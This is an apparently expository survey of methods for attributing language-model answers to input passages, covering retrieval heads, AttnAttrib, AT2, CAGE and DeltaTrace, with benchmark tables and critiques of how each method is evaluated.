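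- **Adversarial SQuAD** (276 questions, 1,506 inputs). The edits add misleading sentences from an earlier study. The number is the importance of names and numerals in the question, and a high value predicts that the model will keep its answer.

The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with the AUC in brackets. The AUC measures how well the number separates the two outcomes without a threshold, and an AUC of 50 is no better than chance.

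| Method | Yes-no | Bridge | Adversarial SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicting the commoner outcome | 52.0 | 56.0 | 52.1 |
| Model's confidence | 64.0 (49.8) | 66.0 (65.9) | 58.3 (57.8) |
| LIME | 72.0 (73.6) | 74.0 (71.4) | 67.7 (68.3) |
| SHAP | 72.0 (70.5) | 76.0 (75.0) | 65.9 (68.3) |
| Integrated gradients | 72.0 (75.2) | 72.0 (77.9) | 61.6 (61.1) |
| DiffMask | 66.0 (60.2) | 68.0 (62.3) | 57.6 (53.6) |
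| Archipelago (pairwise) | 56.0 (53.2) | 62.0 (57.5) | 58.6 (56.2) |
| Attention attribution, all layers at once | 66.0 (63.6) | 72.0 (79.1) | 69.4 (72.5) |
| Attention attribution, layer by layer | 84.0 (87.9) | 78.0 (81.7) | 70.0 (72.1) |

The layer-by-layer method had the highest accuracy on all three sets of questions, but its lead was convincing only on the yes-no questions, whose answers aren't spans. There it predicted 42 of 50 cases correctly, compared with 36 for the best single-token methods. On bridge questions it beat SHAP by one question. On adversarial SQuAD it beat LIME by about six questions, but changing all layers at once worked just as well.

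The accuracies are also too optimistic, because Ye and colleagues chose each threshold to give the best result on the same questions. For example, the model's confidence had an AUC of 49.8 on yes-no questions, so it carried no useful information, yet the best threshold still gave 64% accuracy, 12 points more than always predicting the more common outcome. The AUC is therefore the fairer measure for comparing methods.

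The results also don't establish that pairwise explanations are better in general. Archipelago, which measures pairwise interactions by masking nearly all the other tokens, was one of the weakest methods, perhaps because so little of the text remained. The test also doesn't score individual pairs. For the yes-no questions, it adds up every link that involves a property word, whatever the other word is. Attention attribution's advantage may therefore come from how it calculates its scores rather than from the pairwise format.

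Ye and colleagues wrote a rule by hand for each type of question to link explanations to the model's behaviour. Different rules might have changed the ranking, especially for DiffMask, which gives high scores to many tokens. Anyone explaining answers to a new type of question would have to write and check a new rule.

The explanations also fail to show position effects, because they score a word without separating its meaning from its place in the text. When Ye and colleagues changed the order of the paragraphs, the answer often changed too, possibly because the model had learned that answers tend to come in the first paragraph. In the plots by van Aken and colleagues, tokens from the same sentence still formed groups in the seventh layer, which also suggests that position has a lasting influence. The simplest check is to reorder the paragraphs and run the model again.

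### Learning the link, and what replaced span models

In *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, Ye and Durrett (2021) replaced the hand-made rules with learned ones. They tried to predict when a RoBERTa span model trained on SQuAD would be wrong on other data. For each answer, they added up the LIME or SHAP scores by type of word and by part of the input, such as proper nouns in the question. A classifier trained on 500 examples then predicted whether the answer was correct. They averaged the results over 20 random splits into training and test data, which avoids choosing a threshold on the test questions.

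| Accuracy at predicting whether the answer is correct | Adversarial SQuAD | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same features without explanations | 63.6 | 71.2 | 64.7 |
| With LIME | 70.3 | 72.0 | 65.7 |
| With SHAP | 69.3 | 71.8 | 65.3 |

Explanations helped a lot when a sentence had been added to mislead the model, but otherwise they helped by one point or less. They probably make it easier to see that a model ignored a name in the question than to see other causes of error. The experiment doesn't directly test faithfulness, since a score can help predict mistakes without describing how the model reached its answer. It also leaves out attention attribution, so it can't confirm the earlier result on yes-no questions.

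Models that generate answers as text have since largely replaced models that mark answer spans in a passage. According to Hugging Face, which maintains the widely used Transformers library, the T5 model turned every language task into text generation, so question answering no longer needed its own architecture. Release notes collected by DepScope list the library's ready-made question-answering tool among those removed or updated in version 5. Span models still work, but the official guide now loads them directly, according to a Hugging Face forum thread, *Chapter 1 questions*.

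An answer that a model generates may paraphrase the passage or combine several parts of it, so there may be no start or end position to explain. Some attention heads in generative models still locate the answer in the supplied text, but the score to be explained must come from the words the model writes.

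## Explaining the tokens of a generated answer

A ten-token answer has ten explanations, one per token. Each can attribute its token to earlier tokens in the answer as well as to the question and the passage.

### One explanation for each token

Suppose a model reads the passage "Jordan scored twice. Kim scored once." and answers the question "Who scored?" with "Jordan and Kim". The table shows how far the log-probability of each answer token falls when we hide only one piece of text. The numbers are invented.

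| Answer token | "Jordan scored twice" hidden | "Kim scored once" hidden | "Jordan" in the answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 3.0 | 0.2 | – |
| and | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Kim | 0.1 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Whole answer | 3.2 | 5.7 | 1.5 |

The token "and" depends on the second sentence because generating "and" commits the model to naming another player. An explanation of the whole answer therefore ranks the second sentence first, which would mislead someone who asked why the model named Jordan. It is better to explain the token that settles that question, which here is the first token.

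"Kim" also depends on "Jordan" in the answer, which marks Jordan as already named. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, tested this effect by asking Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor, with no passage to read. They added noise to the vectors of the earlier answers, then restored the original activations of chosen components. The most effective restorations raised the probability of the next answer by about 0.55, so it depended heavily on the earlier answers.

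Yan and Jia also projected each component's output onto the vocabulary. At every step, the feed-forward blocks promoted all three answers, including those already generated, and attention then lowered the logits of the earlier answers in the late layers. A large attention weight on an earlier answer can therefore mean that attention is suppressing it. These results come only from questions where all three answers were correct. Llama met this condition for 122 of 168 countries but only 261 of 2,077 artists.

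### Retrieval heads

When a generated answer copies words from a supplied text, a small set of attention heads does much of the copying. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, called them retrieval heads. To find them, they hid a short sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text and asked a question that only the needle answers. A head copies a token if the input token with its largest attention weight lies in the needle and is the same as the token the model is writing. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set that head $h$ copies, the head's score is

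$$\text{retrieval score}(h)=\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}.$$

Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. Only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, their threshold for a retrieval head, and 45% to 73% scored zero.

The score records only where a head attends, so they also masked heads to see which ones affected the models' answers. Masking the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score on the needle test below 50, while masking random heads did much less damage. Masking retrieval heads also lowered Mistral 7B's F1 score on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%. It hurt step-by-step reasoning, in which the model must refer back to the question, but made little difference when the model answered the same kinds of question directly, presumably from memory.

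This makes retrieval heads a natural place to look for the source of an answer. But the score counts only exact copying, so it can miss heads that find evidence the model then paraphrases or reasons about, as *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out. The active heads also change from token to token. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the copying test separately to each generated token. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 13 heads were active per token, but 238 of the 1,024 heads were active at least once.

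Lin and colleagues compared the active heads with a fixed list of the model's top 20 retrieval heads and found a Jaccard similarity (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) of 0.35. It fell to 0.12 when they extended the list to 100 heads. They conclude that the active heads don't come from a slightly larger fixed pool, but 13 active heads can't have a similarity above 0.13 with a list of 100, so 0.12 suggests that nearly all of them were on the longer list. A similar rough calculation puts about two-thirds of them on the list of 20. A method that uses one head may therefore miss the source of some tokens, while one that uses a hundred should miss few.

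*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) found a similar dependence in newer Qwen and Gemma models while they reasoned in writing. Ablating heads chosen for a retrieval step caused the model to retrieve the wrong item next more often than ablating random heads from the same layers did. The effect was less consistent on answers given without written reasoning, but only 13% to 29% of those answers were right before ablation, so accuracy had little room to fall.

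### AttnAttrib: reading one head

In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) built an attribution method, AttnAttrib, from a single attention head, which they chose by its effect on the answer. They wrote short passages for 1,000 factual questions and replaced the true answer in each passage with a similar one. For example, a passage might place the Space Needle in New York instead of Seattle, so a model that answers "New York" must have used the passage.

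They then ran the model on the altered passage and on a corrupted version about something else. They copied one component's activation at the last position from the corrupted run into the first run, and recorded the probability $P$ that the model still gave the passage's answer. The component's score is $1-P$, averaged over the questions. Copying the activations of about ten heads together raised the score above 0.95. Among the important heads, they picked the one whose attention was most concentrated within the passage. For Vicuna 7B, an open model built on Llama, this was head 30 in layer 18.

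Explaining a new answer then needs no extra run of the model:

1. As the model writes each answer token, record the chosen head's attention weights over the passage.
2. Find the sentence that contains the largest weight.
3. Rank the sentences found in this way by their largest weights and return the top few.

Basu and colleagues compared AttnAttrib with four alternatives: asking the model to name its source along with the answer, asking it afterwards, using a separate language model to find the sentence most similar to the answer, and using gradients. AttnAttrib did better on the question-answering datasets, including NQ-Swap, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, where its F1 score was about 20% higher. Vicuna's results got worse on passages longer than the 2,048 tokens it supports, but Llama 3 8B's did not.

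In these comparisons, a method was counted as right if it returned the sentence marked as the source of the answer. That sentence normally contains the answer's words, so a plain text search would have been a useful baseline, but Basu and colleagues don't report one. They come closer to testing influence in their experiments with news summaries and long answers, where they removed the top-ranked sentences and measured the change in the response's log-probability. AttnAttrib again did better than the alternatives.

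In a further experiment, Basu and colleagues replaced the answer in the passage with something implausible, such as a dash, so that the model answered "Seattle" from memory instead of using the passage. The chosen head still put a high weight on the replacement. Attention can therefore show where an answer is, or should be, in a passage without showing that the model used it.

The information was available but too weak to decide the answer. Increasing the attention to the replacement in the most important layers made the model give the passage's version on 92% of these questions. When average values instead replaced the outputs of the feed-forward blocks that mattered most for recall, the model did so on 68%. The head's weight was only one influence on the logits, and the recalled answer had outweighed it.

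### AT2: one coefficient for each head

AT2, short for "Attribution with Attention", uses every head and learns how much to rely on each. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give head $h$ in layer $l$ a coefficient $\theta_{lh}$. If $a^{lh}_{tj}$ is the weight the head gives to input token $j$ when the model writes answer token $t$, the score of a piece of text $s$ for an answer $Y$ is

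$$\tau_s=\sum_{l,h}\theta_{lh}\;\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{t\in Y}\sum_{j\in s}a^{lh}_{tj}.$$

Suppose one head gives weights of 0.5 and 0.1 to the sentences about Jordan and Kim, and another gives 0.1 and 0.6. The plain average is slightly higher for Kim (0.35) than for Jordan (0.3). If the two heads have coefficients of 3 and 0.2, the weighted scores are 1.52 for Jordan and 0.42 for Kim.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn the coefficients from ablations. They hide a random half of a training example's tokens by blocking all attention to them, and record the probability of the original answer. They repeat this 32 times for each example and adjust the coefficients so that the summed scores of the visible tokens correlate as closely as possible with the logit of that probability. With 2,000 examples, training takes 64,000 runs of the model. Training happens once per model, and the same coefficients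 then apply to new texts.

The alternative is to fit a separate linear model to ablations of each text, as LIME does. At 32 ablations per text, training AT2 takes as much compute as explaining 2,000 answers that way, so AT2 is better suited to a system that handles many answers than to someone investigating one.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 with Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini on summarisation and question answering, using the top-$k$ drop and the linear datamodeling score. AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and gradient lengths, and was about as good as fitting a new model to many ablations of each text. The gain over averaged attention was especially large for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did badly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

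AT2 is also fast. On HotpotQA with Llama 3.1 8B, it took less than half the time of one forward pass and less than an eighth of the time of one backward pass. This was true even when it had to recompute the attention weights, which many fast implementations of attention don't store. In another experiment, the model answered HotpotQA questions again with only the passages AT2 ranked highest. This improved its answers more than choosing the passages by averaged attention or by 32 ablations per text.

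Some models write out intermediate thoughts before answering, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues also treated the sentences of these thoughts as sources. With a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, AT2 again beat the two baselines that need little compute and came close to repeated ablation.

AT2's training and tests both define influence as the effect of ablation, so if blocking attention to a sentence gives an odd result, AT2 learns to predict that result and scores well on the tests for doing so.

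Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, define removal differently. Instead of hiding a prompt token, they average over every token that could have stood in its place, weighted by how likely the model finds each one given the rest of the prompt. If $r$ is the response and $p$ is the prompt, the score of token $i$ is

$$A_i=\log\frac{P(r\mid p)}{\sum_{w}P(w\mid p_{\neg i})\,P(r\mid p_{i\to w})},$$

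where $p_{\neg i}$ is the prompt with position $i$ unknown and $p_{i\to w}$ is the prompt with token $w$ there. This avoids gaps, but it also gives almost no credit to a word that the rest of the prompt makes obvious, even if the model relied on it. Computed in full, it needs a run of the model for every vocabulary entry at every position. Shilpika and colleagues applied it to eight models but only seven prompts, so its scores may not be typical of other texts.

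Unlike ablation, AT2 also can't distinguish between candidate tokens at the same position. The model computes the attention row before it picks the token, so AT2 would give the same scores for "Jordan" as for "Kim". Its coefficients can be negative, but their signs are set per head, so a sentence that contradicts the answer would still get positive credit if a head with a positive coefficient attended to it. AttnLRP and Layer-wise Target Propagation start from the logit of a particular token, so they are better suited to explaining why the model wrote one name instead of another.

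### When the model already knows the answer

Hiding a passage has little effect if the model would have given the same answer without it. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (July 2026), Trinh, Zhu and Szyller tested how this affects attribution scores. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and two Qwen3 models on a collection of cybersecurity documents, which gave them versions of each model from before and after it learned the material. They built 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with three passages from the fine-tuning documents and three from documents not used in fine-tuning.

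They tested four methods that score passages mainly by how the response depends on parts of the context. One of these, ContextCite, fits a linear model to random ablations of a single text. For each method, they compared the ranking of the passages before and after fine-tuning, using an overlap measure that gives more weight to the top places and equals 1 for identical rankings. The overlap ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.32, so some of the rankings agreed little more than would be expected by chance. For the three methods that use the response's log-probability, the scores also shifted lower after fine-tuning.

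Trinh and colleagues consider this unfaithful, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whether or not the model has also learned the fact. But if the fine-tuned model no longer depends on the passage, a lower score correctly describes the passage's influence. The problem is instead that a low score could mean either that the passage is irrelevant or that it repeats something the model has already learned. The experiment also lacks a comparison with fine-tuning on unrelated documents, which would show how much the rankings change for other reasons.

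Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to tell the two kinds of passage apart. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the methods was built for this, so the researchers added simple rules, such as labelling a passage as new to the model if it had more than an equal share of the total score. The result may reflect these rules as well as the scores, since an irrelevant passage would also get a low score.

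Their other measure uses accuracy instead of probabilities. It compares how much of the full context's benefit remains with only the top passages and how much is lost without them. On Qwen3 32B, the top three passages chosen by a method called TracLLM recovered the full benefit, but removing them eliminated only 44% of it. At least some of the other three passages could evidently provide part of the same benefit.

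Which method looked best depended on the measure. ContextCite had the highest linear datamodeling score in all nine combinations of model and dataset in the main results, as expected, since it fits a linear model to ablations. TracLLM did best in seven of nine settings on the accuracy-based measure.

Trinh and colleagues didn't test AT2, but it probably has the same difficulty because it learns from ablations. AttnAttrib tends to make the opposite error because its head attends to the answer's position in the passage even when the model answers from memory. A simple precaution is to ask the question without the passage. If the model gives the same answer with high confidence, low ablation scores are expected, and a high attention weight is weak evidence that the passage mattered.

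### Following evidence through intermediate text

When a model writes out its reasoning, the passage can also affect the answer indirectly, through what the model has already written. Suppose a model has to add up the goals in "Jordan scored twice. Kim scored once." and writes "Jordan has two goals. With Kim's, that makes three." To get "three", the model may use the "two" in its own first sentence. If we hide "Jordan scored twice" but keep that first sentence, the final answer may hardly change, even though the "two" came from the passage.

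*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* uses a method called CAGE to pass credit back through such steps. For each generated sentence, CAGE uses an existing attribution method to score every earlier sentence in the prompt and the response. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. The table below shows the result for the example, using invented values.

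| Generated sentence | "Jordan scored twice" | "Kim scored once" | "Jordan has two goals" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jordan has two goals" | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| "With Kim's, that makes three" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Read directly, the last row gives the sentence about Kim five times the credit of the one about Jordan. CAGE passes on the 0.4 given to the intermediate sentence, so "Jordan scored twice" gets $0.1+0.4\times0.9=0.46$ and "Kim scored once" gets $0.5+0.4\times0.1=0.54$. If $A$ contains the scores for all pairs of sentences, one calculation covers every route:

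$$Y=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=A(I-A)^{-1}.$$

This is close to attention rollout, with sentences in place of layers.

Walker and Ewetz, who developed CAGE, tested it on two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen3. For school arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant sentences, they measured the share of the necessary sentences that got roughly equal credit. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. With sentence ablation as the underlying method, it raised the share from 0.24 to 0.42 for the smaller Llama model. With integrated gradients on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the share fell slightly, from 0.160 to 0.151. The measure assumes that a model relies on all the necessary sentences about equally.

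They also removed prompt sentences in ranked order and measured the area under the probability curve, where lower is better. CAGE improved every result they report. On MoreHopQA, a dataset of multi-step questions, CAGE reduced the area for Qwen3 8B from 0.305 to 0.230 with ablation scores and from 0.395 to 0.361 with integrated gradients.

These improvements suggest that the indirect routes matter. However, CAGE's rescaling divides all the credit among the sentences present, so the prompt's scores sum to 1 even if the answer came entirely from the model's memory. Setting negative scores to zero also hides suppression, such as an earlier answer that lowers its own chance of appearing again. Walker and Ewetz report that allowing negative scores made the results worse, because the signs oscillated and the contributions cancelled.

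Other researchers extended the idea in 2026. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) estimate how the units of a reasoning text affect one another. Their method uses only the model's log-probabilities and needs a number of runs proportional to the number of units. On five datasets and four reasoning models, their explanations predicted the effects of removing units better than the alternatives did. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces answers back through conversations in which a model uses tools, and *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) does the same for models that reason about images.

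The most influential tokens may not look meaningful. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found high scores concentrated on the question and on spaces and separators in the reasoning. The indent token was the most common, with 29.5% of its occurrences in the top 5% of scores. In one example with Gemma-4-E4B, a small 2026 model from Google, intervening at such a token moved the output towards the alternative answer, so its high score wasn't just noise. Adding up scores by sentence makes the explanation easier to read but hides these tokens.

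### Tests on newer models

Some recent models have fewer attention weights to read. Qwen3.5-9B replaces attention in some layers with linear attention, which stores earlier text in a memory that it updates at each token. These layers have no ordinary attention weights, so AttnAttrib and AT2 would capture only part of how information moves.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works on both kinds of layer. It runs the model once on the original prompt and once with every token under study replaced by an end-of-text token. It scores the same stored response in both runs, including the reasoning, so a passage gets credit for making the intermediate steps more likely as well as the final answer. It then works backwards through the model, dividing the difference between the two scores among the tokens under study.

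Where backpropagation uses the slope at a single point, DeltaTrace uses the average slope between the two runs. In the earlier example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the average slope from 0 to $x=2$ is 0.5, which gives $x$ the correct score of 1. In an attention head, the weights $P$ and the values $V$ both change between the runs, and the method splits the change in the output exactly:

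$$\Delta(PV)=\bar P\,\Delta V+\Delta P\,\bar V,$$

where the bars are averages of the two runs. Tokens therefore get credit for changing where a head attends as well as for the content it moves.

Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on 1,243 examples. The table gives some of the results for Qwen3 8B, again as the area under the curve when the top-ranked tokens are removed first, so lower is better. FlashTrace, another method from 2026, also traces importance through the response.

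| Task | Ablation | AttnLRP | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving eight values for one key | 0.351 | 0.285 | 0.183 | 0.116 |
| Retrieving values for eight keys | 0.499 | 0.377 | 0.352 | 0.429 |
| HotpotQA | 0.133 | 0.155 | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| MATH | 0.380 | 0.368 | 0.349 | 0.232 |
| MoreHopQA | 0.249 | 0.286 | 0.128 | 0.070 |

DeltaTrace had the best result on 10 of the 13 tasks. On Qwen3.5-9B, it was compared only with FlashTrace and beat it on nine. The two methods took about as long, 11.4 seconds for DeltaTrace and 12.2 for FlashTrace over 16 examples. But the deletion test replaces tokens with the same end-of-text token that DeltaTrace uses for its second run, which probably gives DeltaTrace an advantage. The comparison also leaves out AT2.

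Reading selected attention heads still works on at least some 2026 models. *MultAttnAttrib* (2026) uses eight heads, chosen with 90 test items, to find the evidence for an answer in long documents with text and images. In its main comparison, on a Qwen model, it was the only method with an F1 score above 0.58 for text, images and both together. It also applies the method to Gemma-4-26B and two other models, choosing heads separately for each. These scores measure whether the method found the right evidence, not whether the model used it.

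### Influence and support

Researchers distinguish contributive attribution, which identifies the passages that influenced an answer, from corroborative attribution, which identifies the passages that support it. A passage can do either without doing the other.

| | Supports the answer | Doesn't support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Influenced the answer | The model took the fact from it | The model misread it, or it misled the model |
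| Didn't influence the answer | The model knew the fact, or another passage also stated it | It was irrelevant |

To check whether a passage influenced the answer, a user removes or changes the passage and runs the model again. To check whether it supports the answer, a person or a second model trained on natural language inference judges whether the answer follows from it. The main test for AttnAttrib, agreement with marked evidence, measures support, while the ablation tests for AT2 measure influence.

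A method can do well at finding the necessary facts but badly on the deletion test. On HotpotQA, Liang and colleagues also checked whether each method's top sentences included every fact marked as necessary. AttnLRP's did for 87.5% of the questions, the highest rate of the seven methods, yet it had the worst result on the deletion test. The comparison used only 48 questions, and the two tests grouped the tokens differently, but such a reversal would be unlikely if both measured the same thing.

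Someone verifying an answer needs a passage that supports it, whether or not the model used that passage. A developer investigating a wrong answer needs the passage that influenced it, even if no careful reader would cite that passage. Confusing these two kinds of passage can do harm when a system learns from the scores. Trinh and colleagues give the example of SelfCite, which rewards a model for citing sentences whose removal changes its response. If the model already knows a fact, removing the sentence that states it changes little, so a correct citation may earn almost no reward.
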